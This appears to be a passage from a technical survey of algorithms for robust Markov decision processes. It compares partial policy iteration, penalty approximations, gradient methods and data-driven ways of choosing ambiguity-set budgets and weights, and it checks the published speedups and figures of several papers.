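With shared budgets, the advantage of partial policy iteration over value iteration in the weighted problems falls from a factor of 16.5 at 500 states to 3.2 at 1,000, the largest size. The time for value iteration less than doubles between these sizes, although the time for 200 sweeps grows 4.5 times. Value iteration must therefore have stopped after fewer than half as many sweeps in the larger problem, and Ho and colleagues do not explain why. The time for partial policy iteration grows by a factor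 of 9.7, close to the eight or nine that the size of the problem suggests. The smaller advantage is therefore probably not due to slow evaluation of optimal policies that mix many actions, each of which needs its own response function.

### The claim of four orders of magnitude

Ho and colleagues conclude that their methods together are up to four orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a commercial linear-programming solver, for both separate and shared budgets. They published no time for a complete run with Gurobi, so no single entry in their tables shows this. The largest speedup for updates alone is about 1,600. To reach 10,000, one has to combine it with the gain from the outer loop:

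| 500-state inventory problem | Gain per update | Gain from the outer loop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, equal weights | 1,620 | 9.9 | 16,000 |
| Separate budgets, unequal weights | 21 | 67 | 1,400 |
| Shared budget, equal weights | 87 | 9.1 | 800 |
| Shared budget, unequal weights | 18 | 16.5 | 300 |

The two speedups can be multiplied because the claim is about replacing both the solver and the outer loop. Their product of 16,000 depends on the doubtful time of 0.36 seconds for 200 updates, but the results on the 1,000-state problem support it. On that problem, Gurobi had not finished 200 sweeps after 10,000 seconds, while partial policy iteration solved it in 0.59 seconds. The ratio is at least 17,000 if value iteration needs 200 sweeps or more.

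However, a linear-programming solver was a weak baseline, because Petrik and Subramanian's sorting algorithm had been available since 2014. Compared with value iteration using fast updates, the new outer loop saves a factor of 10 to 15 at these sizes.

The evidence is weaker for shared budgets. The product is 9,600 for the 100-state inventory problem with equal weights, but this would mean that value iteration took nearly 12,000 sweeps, when about 1,380 cut the error a thousandfold. Assuming 1,380 sweeps for Gurobi, the speedup is about 1,100. At 1,000 states, the same assumption gives a speedup of at least 4,900, and the true figure could be above 10,000 because the researchers stopped Gurobi early. With unequal weights and a shared budget, the product for 1,000 states is only 73.

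### Exact solutions, convex programs and games

Partial policy iteration stops at a set tolerance. Other theoretical work bounds the number of operations needed for an exact solution. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model, regardless of how many digits the model's numbers have. Ye proved in 2011 that ordinary policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any fixed discount factor. The comparable results for robust models date from 2026.

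When budgets are separate, Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bound the number of policies that exact robust policy iteration can visit. An action's shortfall is the amount by which its worst-case value falls below the optimum when the optimal values apply from the next step on. Let g be the largest shortfall among the current policy's actions. The policy's gap to the optimum is then between g and g/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Each improvement multiplies the gap by at most γ, so after enough rounds it is below g/2. From then on, no policy can use the action responsible for g, because that policy's gap would be at least g. Every T rounds therefore permanently eliminate at least one suboptimal action, where T depends only on γ.

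At γ = 0.995, T is 1,196. For the 500-state inventory model, which has up to 94,000 state-action pairs, the bound allows more than 100 million policies, so it is useful as a theoretical guarantee but not for predicting running time.

The evaluation step needs its own bound because nature has infinitely many choices. Restricting nature to the corners of its ambiguity set turns the problem into a game with finitely many moves, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that an earlier claim of polynomial time did not account for this growth. Their result covers separate ambiguity sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. They track how much probability moves between successors from round to round and show that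 these amounts can have only a limited number of different magnitudes. An AI mathematics system at Google DeepMind later strengthened one of the combinatorial results behind the proof.

Zhong and Ye credit Asadi and others with a similar theorem for L1 sets, and improve the bounds. Let M be the number of state-action pairs. At a fixed discount factor, their bounds on the total number of operations are of order

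```
equal weights:      (M − S + 1) (S⁴ + MS)
unequal weights:    (M − S + 1) (S⁷ + MS log(2 + S))
```

With equal weights, the worst distribution depends only on the order of the successors' values, which is why sorting works. As long as that order stays the same, the worst distribution does not change, which limits the number of rounds in an evaluation. With unequal weights, it also depends on the sizes of the differences between values, so the argument fails and the bound becomes much larger. For 1,000 states, S⁷ is 10²¹, but partial policy iteration solved the weighted inventory problem of that size to its tolerance in seven seconds.

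Linear programming can also solve an ordinary decision process, without an outer loop. It finds the smallest values v that are at least as high as the updated value of every action. In a robust model, this constraint multiplies two unknowns, the values and nature's probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex. *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2022) presents the first convex formulation for both kinds of rectangular set. According to Zhong and Ye, this formulation uses a change of variables and an added entropy term, so it approximates the original problem.

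Zhong and Ye construct an exact linear program for separate budgets by writing a run of robust policy iteration as constraints, with one copy for each round. The program's size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but for the 500-state inventory model their upper bound on the number of variables is on the order of 10¹⁷. No one could solve a program that large directly. Its value is theoretical, since any advance in general linear programming now carries over to these robust models.

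*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) starts from the game between the decision maker and nature. Its framework avoids constructing the game explicitly, which matters when each ambiguity set has very many corners. The framework handles L1 balls among other sets. It also covers objectives without discounting, such as long-run average reward, where the contraction argument behind partial policy iteration does not apply. A user can stop the computation at any time with a guaranteed bound on the remaining error.

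Zhong and Ye show that a model with s-rectangular sets and rational data can have an irrational optimal value and a unique optimal policy with irrational probabilities. A solver that works with fractions or decimals cannot always represent such a solution exactly, so it needs a tolerance like the one in partial policy iteration.

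## Cheaper updates that approximate the worst case

Homotopy and bisection find the true worst case in the ambiguity set. If we enlarge the set until the minimisation has a closed-form solution, the robust update becomes an ordinary update minus a penalty. Other methods keep the original set and either stop each minimisation early or improve the policy in small steps, computing the worst case only to find the direction of each step.

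### A penalty instead of a minimisation

For one state and action, we can write nature's choice as p = p̄ + x, so the expected value is p̄ᵀz + xᵀz. With an unweighted L1 set, the absolute values of the entries of x must sum to at most κ, the entries themselves must sum to zero because probabilities sum to 1, and no entry of p̄ + x can be negative.

Suppose we keep only the first condition. Nature then spends the whole budget on the entry of z with the largest absolute value, and the expected value falls by κ times that entry. If we also keep the second condition, nature can move at most κ/2, as in the sorting algorithm. Without a floor at zero, it takes all of this from the successor with the highest z and gives it to the one with the lowest:

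```
norm penalty:     p̄ᵀz − κ maxᵢ |zᵢ|
range penalty:    p̄ᵀz − (κ/2) (maxᵢ zᵢ − minᵢ zᵢ)
```

The norm penalty is the L1 case of a result by Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They allow a general norm and use its dual for the penalty. The dual of L1 is the largest absolute entry. Their rewards do not depend on the successor state, so the penalty applies to γv rather than to z. Their set also includes changes to the transition probabilities that do not sum to zero. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) called this set unrealistic in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* and restored the sum-to-zero condition, which gives the range penalty.

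On the four-state example, with z = (4, 3, 2, 1) and p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the results are:

| Budget κ | Exact value | Range penalty | Norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 |

At κ = 1, the range penalty corresponds to the "distribution" (−0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and the norm penalty to (−0.8, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), whose entries sum to zero. No real distribution can give z an expected value below 1, its lowest entry.

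For both penalties, the enlarged set contains every distribution in the original one, so the penalised value is never above the true worst case. If the iteration converges, the result is a lower bound on the policy's return, though it may be too low to be useful.

Another defect of the norm penalty is that it depends on where we put the zero of the value scale. If every action in every state has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.995, every state is worth −200 whatever the transition probabilities are. The range penalty is correctly zero here. The norm penalty lowers the value to about −980 with a budget of only 0.004, and with a budget of 0.006 the value falls without limit.

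Derman and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the budget. For L1 sets, the penalised update is a contraction if κ is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.995. For the 2-norm, this limit is smaller by a factor of √S. They add a second limit to ensure that higher values never lead to lower updated values. They write it as a minimum over pairs of unit vectors and call its interpretation unclear. For the 2-norm, it is the smallest nominal transition probability in the state, so a single impossible transition rules out any positive budget.

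If only the rewards are uncertain, a penalty can match the worst case exactly, since rewards, unlike transition probabilities, do not have to be non-negative or sum to 1. Derman and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning algorithms that penalise a policy for being too deterministic are often robust, as such a penalty is equivalent to guarding against a certain set of reward functions.

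### When the range penalty is exact

The range penalty is exact if the successor with the highest z can supply all the probability that nature wants to move:

```
κ/2  ≤  nominal probability of the successor with the highest z
```

If several successors tie for the highest z, their probabilities are added together. In the example, the limit is κ = 0.4, the first breakpoint of the response function. The penalty extends the function's first segment as a straight line, while the true function flattens out as nature turns to less damaging donors. The error is the sum, over these lower donors, of the probability taken from each times the gap between its z and the highest z. At κ = 1, nature takes 0.3 from the successor with z = 3, so the error is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

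Kumar and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the budget κ is small enough for every change in the set to give a valid distribution. Each successor must then be able to lose κ/2 in probability, so κ can be at most twice the smallest nominal probability. With 1,000 successors, the smallest probability is at most 0.001, so the budget is at most 0.002.

The weaker condition is also hard to meet in a model with many successors. In the 500-state inventory model, demand has a standard deviation of 75 items, so no single level of demand has a probability much above 0.005. The penalty is exact only up to a budget of about 0.01, except for states at the ends of the range, where several levels of demand lead to the same state.

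Beyond this limit, the updates may not even converge. The contraction argument for the robust update requires probabilities whose absolute values sum to 1, and negative entries raise that sum. Suppose a good state has a reward of 1 and always returns to itself, so it is worth 200 at γ = 0.995. A bad state has no reward, moves to the good state with nominal probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. Only the bad state is uncertain, with a budget of 0.3. In the true worst case, the system never leaves the bad state, which is therefore worth 0. The range penalty moves 0.15, which makes the probability of reaching the good state −0.05 and the probability of staying 1.05. Each sweep then multiplies the bad state's value by 0.995 × 1.05, or about 1.045, and subtracts an amount proportional to the good state's value. Starting from zero, the bad state's value decreases without bound.

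### Impossible transitions and identical budgets

Kumar and colleagues noticed that the plain range penalty lets nature use impossible transitions, such as a jump across a grid where the system can move only one square at a time. They exclude these "forbidden" successors by taking the highest and lowest values only over states that the action can reach. Their formula for L1 sets is correct, but their general formula for other norms gives forbidden states a value of zero, which is not the same as leaving them out.

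This correction also matters for the choice of policy. Suppose all state-action pairs have the same separate budget, rewards do not depend on the successor, and the range covers every state in the model. The penalty is then the same for every action in every state. Subtracting it lowers all values equally and does not change the ranking of the actions, so the "robust" policy is the nominal one.

The plain range penalty can rank actions differently from the true worst case. The action in the four-state example has a nominal value of 2.6 and a true worst case of 1.4. A second action, which always leads to the successor with z = 2 under the nominal model, has a nominal value of 2.0 and a true worst case of 1.5. Both have a budget of 1, so a robust planner should choose the second. The plain range penalty subtracts 1.5 from both nominal values, leaving 1.1 and 0.5, which ranks the first action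 higher. If nature can assign probability only to successors with positive nominal probability, the second action has a range of zero, keeps its value of 2.0, and ranks first.

### Shared budgets and weighted norms

With a shared budget, nature uses its whole budget on the action that the policy plays most often, because the relaxed problem makes a unit of budget equally damaging on every action. Let σ be the range penalty for the full budget, and sort the actions by their nominal values Q₁ ≥ Q₂ ≥ … ≥ Q_A. A policy loses σ times its largest action probability, so it should spread its probability evenly over the best few actions. Kumar and colleagues give the update as

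```
max over k   ( Q₁ + … + Q_k − σ ) / k
```

The policy plays each of the top k actions with probability 1/k, because the slopes of the response functions are all the same here and the exact method makes each action's probability inversely proportional to its slope.

For the two actions A and B in the section on bisection, the nominal values are 2.6 and 2.5, the budget is 0.9, and σ = 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Playing A alone gives 1.25, and the even mixture gives 1.875. The exact optimum is 1.9, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The approximate policy does guarantee 1.875, because B has enough probability on its best successor for nature to carry out the attack, so the approximation loses only 0.025 in this case.

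The update sorts the actions once per state, so a sweep takes on the order of S²A + SA log A operations, compared with S²A log(SA) for bisection with equal weights.

The penalty and the policy depend on the norm. For the L2 norm, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, and the policy plays each action with a probability proportional to the amount by which its nominal value exceeds the state's robust value. For norms other than L1, L2 and L∞, the program needs a binary search of 30 to 50 steps.

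The approach is promising for weighted L1 norms, where the exact methods slow down most. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that it extends to any norm if budgets are separate. For a weighted L1 norm, the penalty is κ times the steepest ordinary slope in the homotopy method's list, which is the largest (zⱼ − zᵢ)/(wᵢ + wⱼ). This slope equals the minimum over ω of the largest |zᵢ − ω|/wᵢ, so a one-dimensional search can find it without listing the pairs. In the earlier example with weights (1, 1, 2, 2), the steepest slope is 1. At a budget of 0.5, the penalised value is 0.80, compared with an exact value of 0.81.

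### What the reported times compare

Derman and colleagues timed their method on a 5 × 5 grid. Evaluating one policy took 0.008 seconds in the ordinary model, 0.02 seconds with the penalty, and 54.8 seconds with a solver for each minimisation. Complete runs of modified policy iteration, with one evaluation sweep per round, took 0.01, 0.03 and 118.6 seconds. The penalty and the solver gave the same values, which the researchers took as confirmation of their theorem. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 would have changed the answer, so the solver presumably also worked on the enlarged set. If so, the experiment measures the speed of the closed form but not the error from enlarging the set.

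Kumar and colleagues ran their tests on randomly generated models and solved the linear programs with SciPy, a free Python library. With 50 states and 10 actions, a sweep with separate budgets took 1.5 times as long as an ordinary sweep when it used the range penalty, and 6,622 times as long when it used linear programming. With shared budgets, it took 1.2 times as long with the range penalty and 4.9 million times as long with linear programming.

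Neither comparison includes an exact special-purpose method. The related paper *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* says that partial policy iteration depends on an external solver, but partial policy iteration uses homotopy and bisection. For unweighted L1 sets with separate budgets, Petrik and Subramanian's exact sorting method is nearly as fast as an ordinary update, so the penalty can save little time there. It can save more with weighted norms.

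The main argument for the penalty, made in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is that it suits model-free learning, in which a program learns from observed transitions without estimating their probabilities. Sorting requires the nominal probability of each successor, while the penalty requires only the range of the values and the average next value, which observed transitions provide. In a large state space, however, the highest and lowest values may be hard to estimate from samples. The paper also acknowledges that the enlarged set "may include absurd models" and can make policies needlessly conservative. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the method of Derman and others takes almost the same time as solving an ordinary model, but can produce conservative policies for the reasons above.

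The R-contamination model, for which Wang and Zou developed learning algorithms, avoids the problem altogether by using a different ambiguity set. The next state follows the nominal distribution with probability 1 − R, and nature chooses it freely with probability R. The exact worst case is (1 − R) p̄ᵀz + R minᵢ zᵢ, with no negative probabilities. The formula in both papers by Kumar and others mistakenly subtracts the highest value instead of adding the lowest. The set has separate budgets by construction. Because nature takes probability from good and bad successors in the same proportion, the set is less damaging than an L1 set that allows the same total change.

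### Stopping each update early

Homotopy requires the response function to have finitely many straight pieces, which it does not have for sets that limit the 2-norm of the change or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̄ᵢ). Grand-Clément and Kroer developed a first-order method for these two kinds of set with shared budgets in *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs* (2020). First-order methods use only gradients, which are easy to compute here because the objective Σₐ dₐ pₐᵀzₐ is linear in the policy d for fixed p, and in p for fixed d.

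The method alternates between gradient steps for both players and approximate value iteration. In outline:

```
1. for each state, repeat a limited number of times:
       move p a small step towards lower values of Σₐ dₐ pₐᵀzₐ,
            staying inside the ambiguity set
       move d a small step towards the actions with higher pₐᵀzₐ,
            staying a probability distribution
2. average the steps, and use the averages to update v(s)
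3. continue from the current p and d with the new values
```

The method uses averaging because the two players can keep responding to each other without settling, as in the variants of policy iteration that cycle. In the coin-tossing example, the probabilities may circle the even mixture for a long time, while their average approaches it.

As in partial policy iteration, the early rounds need only rough calculations. Since p and d carry over from one round to the next, later rounds start close to the answer.

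Such methods are slow to reach high accuracy. The error of the average typically falls as 1/T after T steps, so one more correct digit takes ten times as many steps, whereas bisection gains a digit with three or four more passes. Unlike a penalised update, an unfinished one can be too high or too low, so the result needs an error margin before it can serve as a guarantee. If every update is within ε of the correct one, the final values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the correct values, or 200ε at γ = 0.995.

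According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and Kroer found in experiments that their algorithms were faster than robust value iteration with commercial solvers.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in small steps that raise its return. They are standard in reinforcement learning because they also work for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, where a separate best action for each state is not an option. In a robust model, each step needs the direction in which the worst-case return rises fastest. We can compute it by finding the worst transition probabilities for the current policy and holding them fixed:

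```
change in return per unit of π(a|s)   =   D(s) Q(s,a)
```

Under the worst-case model, D(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of playing action a in s. After the step, the program projects the policy back onto valid probabilities.

Wang, Ho and Petrik's *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) covers general rectangular sets without enlarging them. An outer loop updates the policy, and an inner loop searches for the worst model by projected gradient steps on the transition probabilities. The return is not a convex function of these probabilities, but the paper proves that the search cannot get stuck at a merely local minimum, because a model is already close to the worst one if no small change to it lowers the return much. The bound on the remaining gradient shrinks only as 1/√T after T inner steps, so reducing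 it a hundredfold takes up to 10,000 times as many steps.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* bounds the number of outer steps needed for an error of ε at order S⁴A²/ε⁴, not counting the work of computing the worst-case gradient at each step. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is about 10¹⁰ steps for an error of 1, ignoring constants. The method may do much better in practice than this worst-case bound, but the bound is no reason to prefer it to partial policy iteration for a model that fits in a table.

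The same paper uses the range penalty to avoid the inner search. In the enlarged L1 set, nature moves probability from the same best state to the same worst state for every action in every state. The worst transition matrix then differs from the nominal one only by a matrix of rank one, which is the product of a column and a row. A standard formula converts the nominal visit counts into the worst-case ones without solving a new system of equations. In random models with 500 states and 50 actions, computing the gradient took 1.3 times as long as in the ordinary model. With linear programming it took 925 times as long for separate budgets and 5,343 times as long for shared ones. (The text says that the linear-programming version scales better with shared budgets, but the measured times show the opposite.)

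The shortcut depends on the enlarged set. In the true worst case, the successors that lose all their probability differ from state to state, and so do the best and worst reachable successors when some transitions are impossible. The difference between the two matrices therefore generally has a higher rank. The paper also leaves open how to obtain unbiased estimates of the corrected visit counts from observed transitions, which limits its argument that the enlarged set suits model-free learning.

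For exact L1 sets, a policy-gradient method still needs a solver for the robust policy update, such as the one partial policy iteration uses in its evaluation step. Other gradient methods leave this solver to the user. For example, Ho and colleagues mention a method by Li and others for separate budgets that assumes access to a routine for the worst-case action values. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also computes the gradient from the worst model, which it obtains in closed form for s-rectangular sets. For non-rectangular sets, it describes the form of the worst model as unknown.

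## Choosing budgets and weights from a batch of data

The solvers described so far take the nominal model, the budgets and the weights as given. In safe policy improvement, these have to come from a log of past transitions, each recording a state, the action taken and the next state. If the log has n transitions for a state-action pair, the natural nominal distribution p̄ is the observed frequency of each next state. To make the robust return a safe lower bound, the ambiguity sets should contain the true distributions p* of all pairs at once with probability 1 − δ, such as 95 per cent. Budgets larger than this requires lower the bound unnecessarily.

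### A budget from a concentration bound

The standard choice of budget goes back to a bound that Weissman and others published in 2003. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a short proof. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any subset Q of the states:

```
‖p̄ − p*‖₁  =  2 max over Q  ( p̄(Q) − p*(Q) )
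```

For a fixed subset, p̄(Q) is the share of n independent transitions that ended in Q. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it exceeds p*(Q) by κ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nκ²/2). There are 2^S − 2 subsets to check, because the two distributions always agree on the empty set and the full set. Adding up the failure probabilities of the subsets gives the first line below. To cover all SA pairs at once, we allow each of them a failure probability of δ/(SA) and solve for κ:

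```
P( ‖p̄ − p*‖₁ ≥ κ )  ≤  (2^S − 2) exp(−nκ²/2)

κ  =  √( (2/n) log( SA(2^S − 2)/δ ) )
```

With five actions and δ = 0.05, a budget of 0.1 requires about 15,700 transitions per state-action pair for 100 states and about 141,000 for 1,000 states, or about 700 million in all for the larger model. Two distributions are never more than 2 apart in the L1 norm, so a budget of 2 excludes no distribution. With 1,000 states, the formula gives a budget above 2 until every pair has more than 350 transitions. A log with 100 transitions per pair, half a million in all, gives a budget of 3.75, so the robust planner evaluates every action as if it could lead to the worst state with certainty.

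A sharper inequality could cut the data requirement by only about half when all 1,000 successors are equally likely. In that case, the average L1 error of the observed frequencies is about √(2S/(πn)), so it takes 64,000 transitions to bring the average down to 0.1. With fewer, a ball of radius 0.1 around the frequencies will usually miss the true distribution. The formula requires about twice those 64,000 transitions.

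A budget shared among actions doesn't help here either. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2026 that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies, for example when the set is estimated from data. But with 1,000 states, applying the same proof to the summed error of all five actions in a state gives a shared budget of 186/√n, compared with 188/√n for the sum of five separate budgets. A modeller who wants a much smaller shared budget has to justify it in some other way.

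### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian modeller updates a prior distribution over p* with the logged transitions to get a posterior. The budget is the smallest radius around the posterior mean that contains 1 − δ/(SA) of the posterior probability. To find it, Petrik and Russell draw samples from the posterior, compute each sample's distance from the mean, sort the distances and read off the quantile. In their example, ten transitions from one state-action pair split 3, 2 and 5 among three successor states. With a flat prior, a 90 per cent credible set for this pair has a radius of about 0.5, compared with 0.9 from the concentration bound.

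The number of posterior samples has to grow with the number of state-action pairs. With 5,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, each pair may fail with a probability of only 1 in 100,000, and locating such a quantile takes at least 100,000 samples per pair.

The prior can also outweigh the data, even when it is flat. A flat Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for probabilities, has the same effect as adding one extra transition to every state. With 1,000 states and 100 observed transitions, ten elevenths of the nominal distribution would come from the prior. A useful prior for a large model has to contain real knowledge, such as which transitions are possible or a formula for the dynamics with a few unknown parameters.

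Petrik and Russell's experiments are consistent with this. In RiverSwim, a small test problem about a swimmer in a river, they used a flat prior, and the credible sets were only slightly better than the concentration bound. In a 20-state population growth model, with the growth equation as the prior, the credible sets were clearly better. In both problems, the robust estimate never exceeded the policy's true return, even though the chosen confidence level allowed it to occasionally, so the credible sets were still larger than necessary.

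### Sets fitted to the value function

If the ball contains p*, the worst case in the ball is no higher than p*ᵀv for every value function v, whatever the policy. The planner needs this to hold only for the value function that the computation returns.

Petrik and Russell prove that if the order of the states by value is known in advance, as it may be when more stock is always better, only subsets of the form "the k worst states" matter. The factor 2^S − 2 in the bound then drops to S, so a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 states requires about 3,700 transitions per pair instead of 141,000. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm also keeps its value functions in that order.

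Their main method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), does without a known order. Let g(v) be the level that p*ᵀv reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). In outline:

```
1. put a first guess of the value function on a list
2. for every state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains,
       for each v on the list, some distribution p with pᵀv ≤ g(v)
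3. solve the robust problem with these balls; call the value function v̂
4. if every ball also contains some p with pᵀv̂ ≤ g(v̂), stop
       otherwise add v̂ to the list and return to step 2
```

These balls need not contain p* or be centred on the estimate. If the list has only one value function, the ball shrinks to a single pessimistic distribution.

The right sets and the value function depend on each other, so RSVF guesses and then checks. The check is valid because the Bayesian guarantee is conditional on the log. Once the log is fixed, v̂ is a fixed vector, and the statement about g(v̂) holds as it would for any other fixed vector. The loop may never end, so a program can stop after a number of rounds and fall back on credible sets for the pairs that still fail.

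In a test with one state and five successors, RSVF's estimate exceeded the true value in 5 per cent of cases, which is the permitted rate, while the estimates from the credible and concentration sets never did. RSVF was again the tightest safe method in the full RiverSwim and population problems, but its estimate never exceeded the true value there, so it too was more cautious than necessary. Each round requires solving a linear program for every state-action pair and solving the full robust problem. Petrik and Russell did not measure running times, saying that they were addressing problems limited by data rather than computation.

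### Weights that follow the values

Another remedy keeps the ball around the estimate but changes its shape. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) shows why shape matters. The paper considers the percentile criterion, the highest return that some policy reaches with posterior probability 1 − δ, which is NP-hard to find exactly. The optimal robust return falls short of it by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span of any state-action pair's ambiguity set, where the span is the difference between the highest and lowest values of pᵀz in the set. Widening the set in directions that leave pᵀz unchanged does not loosen this bound.

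The method for choosing weights comes from Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*. They want the weights that make the worst case as mild as possible:

```
max over w   min over p   pᵀz      subject to   Σᵢ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ κ,    Σᵢ wᵢ² = 1
```

Without the last condition, we could shrink the set to a point by scaling up all the weights. The problem is not convex, so they replace the inner minimum with the range penalty for weighted norms, p̄ᵀz − κ maxᵢ |zᵢ − λ|/wᵢ, which is a lower bound for any number λ. This leaves an easy problem. The best weights make all the ratios equal:

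```
wᵢ  =  |zᵢ − λ| / √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − λ)² )
```

The paper sets λ to the midpoint between the highest and lowest z. In the four-state example with z = (4, 3, 2, 1), the midpoint is 2.5 and the weights are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 3. Changing the probability of the best or worst successor, where errors affect the value most, therefore uses three times as much of the budget as an equal change to either of the others. An unweighted budget of 0.4 corresponds to 0.2 after the weights are normalised. With that budget, the worst-case value rises from 2.0 with equal weights to 2.15 with these weights.

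These weights are poorly suited to the homotopy method because they leave many possible receivers, which slows it down, and produce ties. The ties arise because moving probability from any successor above the midpoint to any successor below it lowers the expected value by the same amount per unit of budget. A successor exactly at the midpoint would get a weight of zero, so a program needs a small positive minimum weight.

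The comparison at a budget of 0.2 is not yet a fair one, because the reshaped set may no longer contain p* with the required probability. The condition on the squared weights is only a stand-in for that requirement. Behzadian and colleagues therefore compute the budget again after choosing the weights:

```
1. solve the nominal model and compute z for every state-action pair
2. choose the weights from these z
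3. find the smallest budgets for which the weighted sets contain p* with probability 1 − δ
4. solve the robust problem with these weights and budgets
```

This also deals with the circularity. The weights are somewhat wrong because they are based on the nominal values from step 1 instead of the robust values. But the guarantee depends only on step 3, which is valid for any weights, so a poor choice only loosens the bound. If the budget comes from a concentration bound instead of a posterior, the weights must not depend on the data used to set the budget, so the logged data must be split between the two. Behzadian and colleagues used one dataset for both. They write that this "does compromise" the guarantees, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing from the printed text.

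*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that can be checked by hand. A single decision has three outcomes with rewards (0.25, 0.25, −1) and a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (10, 10, 1), so the expected reward is 0.19. The paper reports that an equal-weight ball needs a radius of 0.277 for 80 per cent confidence. That radius guarantees a reward of only about 0.02, whereas weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, as Behzadian and colleagues propose, raise the guarantee to about 0.08. The paper gives −0.06 and 0.16 for the two sets, but these values do not follow from its stated budgets. The weights 1 : 1 : 4 come from setting λ = 0. The midpoint rule would instead set λ = −0.375, which is equally far from all three rewards, and so would return equal weights and no improvement. Behzadian and colleagues did not optimise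 λ because preliminary tests showed no significant improvement, but in this example the improvement depends entirely on the choice of λ.

### What the weights gained in tests

Behzadian and colleagues tested five small problems with 20 transitions per state-action pair. These are the returns that the L1 sets guaranteed at 95 per cent confidence, next to the optimal return in the nominal model:

| Problem | States | Nominal | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Concentration bound, equal weights | Concentration bound, optimised |
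|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 63,080 | 25,252 | 47,284 | 12,555 | 29,472 |
| Machine replacement | 10 | −16.8 | −42.0 | −23.7 | −115.0 | −34.5 |
| Population control | about 50 | −4,127 | −25,741 | −12,200 | −27,501 | −27,047 |
| Inventory | about 30 | 163.1 | 3.6 | 15.0 | −8.9 | 0.9 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 11.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Optimised weights raise the guarantee in every row. In the inventory problem, however, even the best L1 set guarantees less than a tenth of the nominal return.

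The Bayesian figures are less reliable than they look because the researchers drew only 20 posterior samples per state-action pair. RiverSwim has 12 pairs, so each budget should be a 99.6 per cent quantile, which 20 samples are too few to estimate. Russel and colleagues, who drew 10,000 samples and had 100 transitions per pair, also found gains. Their Bayesian guarantee rose from 2,278 to 21,591 in RiverSwim and from 295 to 419 in an inventory problem.

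The gains under the concentration bound need another explanation, because the weights alone cannot produce them. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest, the bound for weighted sets is

```
P( ‖p̄ − p*‖ ≥ κ )  ≤  2 Σᵢ 2^(S−i) exp( −nκ² / (2wᵢ²) )       i = 1, …, S − 1
```

The first term alone makes κ/w₁ slightly larger than the unweighted budget. Since no other weight exceeds w₁, the weighted set contains the whole unweighted ball, and its worst case is at least as severe. The gains probably come from a preprocessing step in which Behzadian and colleagues give impossible successors an infinite weight. In RiverSwim, where the swimmer can reach only neighbouring positions, this rules out most of the successors to which nature could move probability. The same step may explain part of the Bayesian gains, if the equal-weight sets lacked it.

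The inequality signs in the paper's conditions for choosing κ are reversed, since δ must be at least as large as the failure probability. In the pseudo-code for the weights, q refers to the dual norm, so the formula for L1 sets is listed under q = ∞, not q = 1.

### Percentiles without a ball

Lobo and colleagues drop the ball altogether. For each state and action, they take M samples of the transition probabilities from the posterior, compute pᵀz for each one, and use a low quantile of the results:

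```
v(s)  ←  maxₐ  ( the α-quantile of p(s,a)ᵀ z(s,a) over the posterior )       with α = δ/S
```

The quantile adapts to z at every sweep, so there are no weights to choose. The update is still a contraction with factor γ, because a quantile, like a minimum, changes by no more than the largest change in the sampled values. The fixed point is a lower bound on the policy's true values with probability 1 − δ.

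Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, any credible region must extend further than the sets implicit in their update in at least one direction, by a factor that grows as √S. For 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a factor of nearly nine. In the three-outcome example, the quantile itself is about 0.15, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for the two balls. (They report 0.17.)

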